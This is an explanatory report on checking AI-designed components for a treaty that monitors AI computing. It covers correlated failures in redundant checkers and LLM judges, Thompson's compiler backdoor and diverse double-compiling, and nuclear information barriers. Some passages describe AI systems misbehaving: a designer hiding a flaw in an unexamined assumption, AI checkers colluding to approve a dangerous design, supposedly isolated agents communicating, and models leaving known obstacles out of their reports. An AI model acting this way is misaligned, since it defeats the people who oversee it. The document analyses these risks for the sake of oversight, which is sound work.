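AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography closer to what people use. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack is still impractically slow, but it roughly halves the number of bits of security, which is a large loss. Halving 128 bits, for example, cuts the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Nobody had deployed HAWK, although its evaluation was fairly far along.

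On 30 November Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could attack the lattice problems behind two current standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers assessed the method and found that, at the sizes in use, it would need far more computing power than older attacks, which are already impractical. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) draws the general lesson that weakening an assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems built on it. Still, Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice both standards use (quoted in thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

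Two days later the NSA urged US agencies to replace older encryption faster, citing further discoveries by AI companies. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also reports that the NSA and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected algorithms.

An AI that knows more about these problems than anyone else could base the recording device's design on an assumption it knows to be false and attach a flawless proof. The weakness would be in the assumption, which is the one line of the proof that no checker examines. The states can reduce this risk by choosing the assumptions themselves, from problems that many people and rival AI systems have tried to solve. They can also have the device compute two fingerprints of each packet with unrelated functions. An operator would then need false data that match both fingerprints, which is at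 least as hard as matching the stronger one.

The states might also want a way to replace a function if it fails. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) mentions an NSA warning that some security functions built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A sealed device is an extreme case. Any way to update it is also a way to tamper with it, and each update would need a new proof. If the states can't update it, they may have to replace every device after a single mathematical discovery.

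How urgent that would be depends on what the function protects. A fingerprint only has to resist forgery until inspectors finish auditing the traffic it covers, which might take a few months. Encrypted secrets need protection for much longer, because a rival can store them today and wait for someone to find a faster algorithm.

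## Whether redundant checks fail independently

When neither tests nor proofs settle whether an opaque component is safe, people can have several checkers examine it and hope that at least one notices any problem. How much this helps depends on how often the checkers miss the same problems.

Suppose three checkers examine the recording device's design, and each misses 1% of dangerous flaws. A flaw gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects all three checkers, such as an error in a textbook they all learned from. With *p* for the chance of a miss and *β* for the shared fraction, the chance that all three miss a flaw is

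*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007.

About one flaw in a thousand now gets through, which is a thousand times the first estimate. Adding even a hundred more checkers with the same weakness would hardly change this rate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which redundant parts fail together for one shared reason.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested and rejected this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

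Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

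Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one point was 0° but forgot that it could also be 180°. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

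Critics objected that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson replied that the version written by their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others. They were careful not to generalise from one small program or to conclude that N-version programming never works.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

People can make the same mistake without ever communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If we pick two programmers at random and give their programs a random input, the chance that both fail is the average of *θ*², which equals

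(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose that for every input, 1% of programmers would write a program that fails on it. Two programs written independently would then both fail on one input in 10,000. Suppose instead that no programmer's program fails on 98% of inputs, but half of programmers would write a program that fails on any given input in the other 2%. A single program still fails 1% of the time, but two programs both fail on one input in 200 (0.02 × 0.5²). Testing programs one at a time would not distinguish the two cases.

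In the model, voting can also do harm. If 80% of programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, a majority vote of three programs is wrong on that input about 90% of the time, while a single program picked at random is wrong 80% of the time.

The structure of a task can make versions of a program fail together even if the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. Bishop (1995) describes one such case, error masking, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if any of 15 conditions is true. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when the other 14 are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If the other conditions are all false on one input in 100, mistakes in any version can affect the output only on that same 1% of inputs. Two versions then fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were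 independent. Knight and Leveson's missile program contains many such combinations, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

The recording device has little error masking, because a fingerprint changes whenever the data behind it change. But some inputs, such as the heaviest traffic, are hard for any design, so devices from two designers could both lose data in the same hour. An operator could also create that traffic deliberately.

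Choosing versions that find different inputs hard would help. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two development methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). With *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for the difficulty of an input under each method, the chance of a joint failure is

(average of *θ*₁) × (average of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent programs would. Bishop reports that this happened with some faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One program's faults produced only a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two never gave the same wrong answer.

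### How much diversity still helps

Redundancy can be worth having even if failures are not independent. Bishop reviewed later experiments in which engineers let three versions vote. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of four compared with a single version. The improvement was limited mainly by nearly identical faults in many of the versions. An experiment on aircraft landing software had more thorough testing and fewer shared faults, and voting reduced failures by a factor of about 13, or about 58 when counting the voting system's ability to correct errors along the way. Three independent versions would achieve far larger reductions.

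In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Each of the 23 models wrote the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

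Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared mistakes. There were 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

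Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. The circle mistake was in too many programs to be outvoted always. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs contained it.

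The states could do better than a majority vote by investigating any disagreement. Suppose 10% of devices are faulty and, pessimistically, all the faulty ones make the same mistakes. In a group of three, a majority is then faulty 2.8% of the time. With two devices and an investigation whenever they disagree, a mistake goes unnoticed only if both are faulty, which happens 1% of the time. This produces some false alarms, which are tolerable if the response is an inspection but less so if it is a military strike.

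None of these arrangements helps if every version correctly follows a mistaken specification. In one of the experiments Bishop reviewed, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults the researchers found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests had removed most of the mistakes made in individual versions, but few of those that came from the shared specification.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the low failure rates critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that components fail independently. Testers would have to wait for components to fail together, which would take as long as testing a single component with a failure rate that low.

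### Correlated errors in AI models

AI models from different companies may not fail independently when used as checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed on the answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

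Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

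Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One grader marked as correct 71% of the answers from a weaker, smaller model in its own family, but only 67% of those from a stronger model.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right one is marked as making the same mistake, and this would happen more often to accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of 84 confident errors by a different kind of AI judge. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of those errors, but they unanimously chose the supposedly correct rating in only 10 cases.

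Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

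independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Judging sentences is partly a matter of opinion, but the panel was also worth about two independent votes when choosing the better of two AI responses.

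Majority voting did even worse on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have picked out the correct answers without already knowing the law.

If 14 AI checkers approve the recording device's design and one reports that a certain input produces a wrong fingerprint, the engineers can check that input themselves and don't need to count votes. A panel of similar models is therefore more useful for finding flaws that people can confirm than for judging whether a design is safe overall, and its unanimous approval is weak evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to identify when agreement between AI judges should not count as evidence, and has risky approvals checked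 against sources.

People can also choose models that are likely to make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared wrong answers to similarity in how the models were produced. Models from different companies may still have been produced in similar ways.

### Whether AI checkers would collude

Honest checkers fail together because they have the same blind spots, but AI systems with goals of their own might also approve a dangerous design on purpose. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent this by arranging the conditions under which the systems work:

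| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| few participants | many participants |
| a scheme that survives if some refuse | a scheme that fails if anyone refuses |
| similar histories and goals | different histories and opposed goals |
| free communication | a few controlled channels |
| repeated dealings and visible actions | single decisions and limited visibility |
| shared knowledge of the situation | ignorance of the situation |

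Drexler thinks the conditions on the right are practical and often desirable anyway. Developers already have reasons to use competing models, to reward critics for finding faults, and to give each system only the information its task requires. A model that starts each task without memory of the last also can't build a relationship with a partner.

Suppose a scheme works only if ten critics all stay silent, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the scheme survives with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten are copies of one model in the same situation, they will probably all make the same choice, and the scheme survives about 70% of the time. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could expect the others to reason as it does. The findings of Kim and Goel that models make similar mistakes on exam questions are a reason for concern, although such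 models don't necessarily have similar goals.

Yudkowsky expects Drexler's approach to stop working once AI systems are capable enough. In point 35 of the list on MIRI's website, he argues that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, or about what that code is likely to be. In his example, one AI secretly wants to make staples and designs a molecular machine, and another secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the design. Without needing to know what the checker wants, the designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. The checker works out that the commitment is genuine and approves the design.

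In this example the two systems meet two of Drexler's conditions, since they have different goals and never hold a conversation, but they can still collude. The offer is in the design itself, which the checker must read to do its job. People could narrow this channel by allowing only a plain circuit description in a fixed format, but they couldn't close it.

The scheme depends on the checker being able to verify what the designer will do much later. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences can't do this. Researchers have proved that some very simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's source code, but predicting a large neural network's future conduct from its code is much harder. A checker that couldn't verify the designer's offer might do better by reporting the flaw and collecting its reward. Drexler's argument is therefore less convincing for the superintelligences that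 he and Yudkowsky discuss than for systems somewhat more capable than people. Nobody knows how capable systems would have to be for the argument to fail, and the overseers might not notice when it did.

Systems may also be harder to keep apart in practice than in theory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

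People can test for collusion to some extent by planting known flaws in designs and seeing whether the checkers report them. This would expose checkers that approve everything, but not checkers that can tell planted flaws from real ones. People can also use checkers that have no goals, such as Lean's kernel, because a designer has nothing to offer them. The danger of collusion is greatest where checking requires judgement.

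### Opposed interests and separate origins

Political parties send their own observers to vote counts, and each observer has a reason to report what a rival would like to hide. Similarly, two states could each use their own recording device and compare the results. This protects against deliberate faults, because a state that plants a hidden trigger in its own device can't expect its rival's device to contain the same one. It protects less well against faults with a shared origin. The devices could fail together if both states used the same AI model to design them or bought chips from the same factory.

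Programmers have a method that uses separate origins to expose deliberate sabotage in compilers. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Compilers are binaries too, and programmers usually produce a new version of a compiler by compiling its source code with the old one.

In a 1984 speech, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker alters a compiler's binary so that it does two extra things. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both alterations to the new binary. The source code stays clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack, and translating it again with the altered compiler reproduces the attack. Schneier on Security's *Countering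 "Trusting Trust"* (2006) recounts that Thompson tried this on an experimental victim and could log in with full privileges and no password. The victims didn't notice even when they inspected the binaries, because the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a way to detect the attack. Let *s* be the compiler's source code and *A* the suspect binary. The method also needs a second compiler, *T*, from a separate origin:

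1. Translate *s* with *A*, and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. A compiler that can translate itself should pass this test, and so does a sabotaged one.
2. Translate *s* with *T*. The result, *B*₁, contains different instructions from *A* because *T* translates in its own way. But if *T* is honest, *B*₁ behaves as the source code describes.
3. Translate *s* again, this time with *B*₁, to get *B*₂.
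4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is unaltered, then *A* and *B*₁ are different forms of the same compiler. Given the same source code, they must produce the same output, so *B*₂ is identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, *B*₂ lacks them and the comparison fails. Wheeler later supported the argument with computer-produced formal proofs in a 2009 doctoral dissertation.

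The comparison requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. One that inserts the time of day, for instance, would cause a false alarm. *T* can be slow, and it can have bugs, because a bug that affects *s* would almost certainly make the binaries differ and so lead to an investigation. For the attack to go undetected, *T* would have to contain sabotage that recognises this source code and makes exactly the same alterations. People who doubt *T* can repeat the test with a third compiler, which the attacker would also have had to corrupt in the same way.

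This check is much less prone to coinciding errors than Knight and Leveson's voters or Kohli's judges. Their errors coincided because many people or models tended to reach the same wrong answer. Here a false approval requires two binaries to match in every bit, which is extremely unlikely to happen by accident.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source code, but not that the source code is harmless. The method would therefore let the two states confirm that a proof about the recording device's software also applies to the binary inside the device, but it would not make an opaque design safe. Each state could supply its own compiler as *T*, so that neither had to trust the other's. They would still need to check that the same AI model had not written both compilers.

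## Whether people can check the strategy and the specifications

Tests, proofs and redundant checks all compare a component with its specification. If the specification describes the wrong job, a component can pass every check and still cause the plan to fail. A strategy whose argument lacks a premise can also fail, even if every component works perfectly. The proposal therefore depends on people being able to judge the strategy and the specifications, which are assumed to be easy to understand.

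### How a clear statement can mislead

A strategy is readable partly because its author has left things out, and readers find it easier to doubt a stated premise than to notice a missing one. The monitoring plan's four premises support the conclusion that neither state will exceed the limit on computation for long. Someone could check all four carefully without noticing that they don't establish that a model trained below the limit is safe, which becomes less likely as training methods improve.

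An AI system that summarises its own work may leave out what its readers most need, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Specifications are often faulty even without a hostile author. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of AI programming, gives a model a task description and then runs hidden tests on its program. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the suspicious ones, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks flawed. Five experienced developers examined the same cases and found 249. One description specified a single space where the hidden test required two. Other tests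 were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed, the kind of mistake a hostile designer could exploit.

The tasks came from ordinary software projects whose developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so people drafting a treaty should do better. But the two reviews matched in only 74% of cases, which suggests that competent reviewers can disagree about whether a specification is flawed.

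Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, explain that specifications for computer chips tend to be incomplete because much of what chip engineers know has never been written down, such as why a design may break a timing rule in one place. An AI designer can violate these unstated assumptions without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues also warn against training engineers who can specify what they want but can't recognise a wrong result. In their view, people who have never done a task find it hard to specify fully, and the proposal asks people to specify devices they couldn't build.

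### Two specifications for the recording device

Suppose the two states require that the device "records all traffic". A formal version might use *R*(*t*) for the set of fingerprints in the device's memory at time *t*, in seconds. For every packet *x* and every time *t*,

if *x* enters a port at time *t*, then *f*(*x*) is in *R*(*t* + 1).

The designer supplies a proof that the device does this whenever it is running, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The table lists some devices for which the proof would be valid and the further requirements that would exclude them.

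| Question | A device that "records all traffic" might | A fuller specification requires that |
|---|---|---|
| What may it send out? | send the site's secrets to its designer | it sends only stored fingerprints, in a fixed format and at fixed times |
| How long must it keep records? | erase each fingerprint after two seconds | it keeps them until both states confirm that the audits are complete |
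| When may it stop? | let the site's operator switch it off | it stops only when both states agree, and records any power cut as a gap |
| Who may update it? | accept new software from its manufacturer | it accepts new software only with a separate key from each state |

The fuller specification still depends on how it defines "packet". Network equipment normally discards a packet if its checksum, a short error-detecting code, is wrong. If the definition includes only packets with valid checksums, the device may ignore all others. An operator could then set the chips to accept packets with wrong checksums and hide a whole training run in them. The states could close this gap by requiring fingerprints of every bit that crosses a port.

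Some requirements conflict. A state worried about its secrets may want the device to erase its memory if anyone opens the case. Its rival will want the records to survive, since otherwise an operator could destroy the evidence of a forbidden run by opening the case. They might agree to treat any erasure as a violation, but then an accidental erasure would also count as one. Engineers can explain these options, but the governments have to decide which failure to risk.

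### Assurance cases

Engineers often set out the reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to smaller claims and finally to evidence. Two common notations for drawing such arguments are Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation.

For the monitoring plan, the main claim might be that neither state can exceed the limit without being caught in time. The four premises would go below it, and the claims that the design is correct, that each device matches the design, and that no cable bypasses a device would go below the recording premise. A proof could support the claim about the design, destructive inspection of sample chips could support the claim that the devices match it, and guards' reports could support the claim about cables. This layout makes it easy to see when a claim has no evidence, or when a proof about the design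 is being used in place of evidence about the finished chips, but it does not reveal claims that nobody thought to include.

Reviewers can also accept a flawed safety case. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it with the support of an independent adviser. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire, which was that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. The review also criticised a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

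Also in 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed safety arguments for real systems and found logical fallacies in them. Neither investigation measured what share of flaws reviewers catch, so the two states couldn't use either one to estimate how likely the plan is to be sound once a reviewer has approved it.

The states could estimate how many flaws their own reviewers miss. Suppose one reviewer finds *a* flaws in an assurance case, a second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same. If the reviewers work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the total number is about *ab*/*c*. If they find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, the estimate is 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. But if some flaws are hard for everyone, as with the inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the estimate will be too low.

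### Judging AI safety proposals

Choosing between strategies requires broader judgement than checking one argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that person's choice 77% of the time.

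The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the expert 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The human figure is high partly because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people were likely to agree. Without that selection, and before any discussion, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, though it reached 68% among judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about afterwards. The 53% figure is more worrying for plans that rely on a humanly understood strategy, because if two people can read the same two short plans and disagree about which is better about half the time,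 whether a strategy is endorsed may depend heavily on who reads it.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. An AI adviser with this bias might favour a strategy because it fits the government's request, even if the request was poor.

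Zvi reports in *AI #195* that if testers remove a shortcut, scores on TASTE decline over time and fall below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. Zvi says one possible explanation is that the models have a different research philosophy. Scores reliably below chance would fit this explanation, because a merely confused model would be right about half the time. TASTE can't show whose philosophy is better, because it counts the experts' choice as correct.

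A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had much chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. Governments would presumably spend longer on a plan to limit AI worldwide.

Researchers can often find out whether a proposal was good by carrying it out. They can rarely do this with a high-leverage plan, because people can't carry it out several times and compare the results.

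Checking whether a strategy's premises are sufficient is easier in one respect than the task in TASTE. If an AI critic reports that the monitoring plan omits models trained below the limit, people can confirm the gap themselves. They have to rely much more on the critic's judgement when it ranks two plans that both have gaps.

### Restating and questioning a specification

Hickey, whose AI agents produced proofs for a compiler and part of a processor, built his working method partly around the danger of proving the wrong statement. The method, which he calls Salt, starts before anyone writes a formal specification:

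1. A person writes down the objective in ordinary prose.
2. An adversarial review looks for contradictions and omissions, and examines which cases the objective covers and which it deliberately excludes.
3. The person answers questions in a recorded interview, and these answers settle what the objective means.
4. The revised requirements include criteria for success, which nobody may change later to fit the result.
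5. AI agents return a design, a formal specification *S*, a proof that the design meets *S*, a set of tests, and a simpler restatement *S*′.

The agents must also prove that *S* implies *S*′. A recording device that meets *S* then also meets *S*′, so the states could approve the device by reading only *S*′, as long as *S*′ is strong enough for the strategy. An author can't use the restatement to make the proof seem stronger than it is.

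The restatement can still be too weak. For example, "Every bit that crosses a port has a stored fingerprint" may follow from *S* whether or not *S* limits what the device sends out. The states have to notice that the restatement contains no such limit.

Salt also lets readers ask the system to expand a definition, justify an assumption or prove a variant of the theorem, and the kernel checks the mathematics in its answers. Asking for the full definition of "packet" would expose the problem with checksums. A hostile system could answer every question correctly without volunteering the important fact, so the readers, or a critic with different interests, need to think of the right questions.

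Some of Salt's tests are controls that should fail, included to confirm that a proof rules something out. The states could do the same by describing a device that leaks secrets, one that erases its records and one that ignores invalid packets, and checking that the specification excludes all three. They could do this before anyone had designed the real device, but it would protect them only against the failures they had imagined.

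### Examining the people who approve a plan

People may also approve a readable specification without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose oral examinations for staff at AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, for up to, say, ninety minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. The auditors would check whether the staff understood the work when they approved it, so cramming for the meeting shouldn't help.

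| Grade | Criteria | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | At least one person can answer each question about the design, the software's behaviour and the process, and at least one has given due consideration to the findings and their analysis | None required |
| Conditional pass | Understanding is lacking in an area that isn't critical | The team must correct this by a deadline |
| Failure | Understanding of something important is seriously lacking, or is poor across an important part of the work | Releases that depend on the work pause until the team corrects the problem |

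Repeated failures would suspend a unit's permission to release anything. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, give some reason to expect failures, because using AI impaired programmers' understanding of a software library they were learning.

Officials who approved the recording device would fail under these rules, because nobody could explain how it was implemented. Bodkin and colleagues make an exception for the internals of AI models, which staff need to understand only as well as is usual in the industry. The two states would need a similar exception for the device's circuits, and could then examine officials on everything else. An auditor might ask why one undeclared site defeats the plan, or what the device does after a power cut.

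The audits sample a company's work because there is too much to examine in full. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. A high-leverage plan might have one strategy and a few dozen specifications, so the states could examine people on all of them. The states would learn whether officials understand the plan as written, but not whether it omits a premise that the auditors have also overlooked.

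### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the position that nobody fully understands a modern software system, and asks what people should record about the limits of their understanding. He sets six conditions. For the recording device they might mean the following:

1. Bounded scope with explicit assumptions: the states record that they understand the device's contract but not its circuits.
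2. Inspectable evidence: engineers from both states can rerun the proof and the tests.
3. Assigned responsibility: a named official in each state answers for the decision to accept the device.
4. Visible unknowns: the states list what nobody has checked, such as unusual patterns of delay between packets.
5. Actionability: someone has the authority and the means to withdraw a device.
6. Maintenance over time: the states review their decision when an assumption fails, as two hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths did in October 2026.

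Dykstra also answers a common defence of opaque components, which Drexler illustrates with spacecraft that no single person understands. People in an organisation can rely on their colleagues' knowledge because they can question those colleagues and hold them responsible. Colleagues also work slowly enough for reviews to keep up, and they often admit when they are unsure. AI agents bear no responsibility by default, work much faster, and tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they are right. Outsiders can also steer the agents through the documents the agents read. Dykstra warns that people can then accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence.

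These conditions would make it harder for a government to forget what it doesn't know. They wouldn't make the device more likely to work, and assigning responsibility is less useful if the failure is an irreversible catastrophe. The list of unknowns would help most before deployment, when the states can still decide that too much is unknown to go ahead.

### Accepting what people do not understand

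Software developers already accept some AI work without understanding it. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 academics and practitioners at a conference in July 2026. One participant would accept things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate that the "blast radius", or possible damage, was more or less bounded. The group broadly agreed that people can accept low-consequence decisions on this basis, but that high-consequence decisions need thorough verification. Another participant became more cautious as a system got closer to having "10 million users in a database".

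The discussion shows how some professionals think but doesn't show whether their rule works. Only five of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire rated their expertise in software architecture as proficient or expert. The rule is still sensible, and a high-leverage plan seems to break it by definition, because such a plan is meant to change the world on a large scale. People would also need to understand the plan well to estimate the damage it might do.

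The two states could satisfy the rule for a while by running the recording device alongside checks they already understand. In the first year, for example, they could also keep inspectors at every site and leave most of the chips switched off. A fault in the device would then do little harm, because nothing would depend on it yet. The same fault could do more damage once the states send the inspectors home and turn the chips back on. They could do this one site at a time, but the device is worth having only if they eventually rely on it.

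## A worked case: monitoring a limit on AI computing

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of the two states' problem since the early 1990s. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner wants them to learn nothing about its design. Both sides therefore have to rely on a device that handles secret data, and each fears that the other has altered it. Their experience is the best available evidence on how far rivals can come to trust the same electronics.

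### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It let inspectors use only simple radiation detectors, and only to confirm that no radiation source was present, according to *The disarmament laboratory* (2019), a study from the Finnish research institute FIIA.

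To verify limits on warheads themselves, researchers have proposed information barriers, which measure the object, analyse the data inside a closed unit and show only a pass or fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the owner must be sure the unit leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure its result comes from a real measurement. Alexander Glaser points out in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it likes. If the inspectors built the machine, the owner would worry about leaks instead.

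The UK and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007. Their first prototype could detect only radioactive cobalt. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this stand-in let both teams discuss the problems without touching on weapon secrets. The second prototype checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, and in 2012 the teams tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code close to the processor's instructions, to find out which would be easier to check.

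Norway and the United Kingdom described the result in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. The project ended the next year. FIIA concludes that building equipment both sides could trust was harder than detecting plutonium, even though the two governments were friendly.

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough to trust. They built a barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. They argue that such a weak processor leaves little room for hidden functions. Its makers also could not have planted a weakness aimed at an inspection system designed forty years later.

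Their barrier sorts gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a reference item. If *T*ᵢ is the reference count in band *i* and *M*ᵢ is the new count, the computer calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

and passes the item if the result is below an agreed threshold. A band with 1,000 counts for the reference and 1,100 for the new item adds 10 to the total, while a perfect match adds nothing. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The results for a cobalt source were clearly different from those for the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each.

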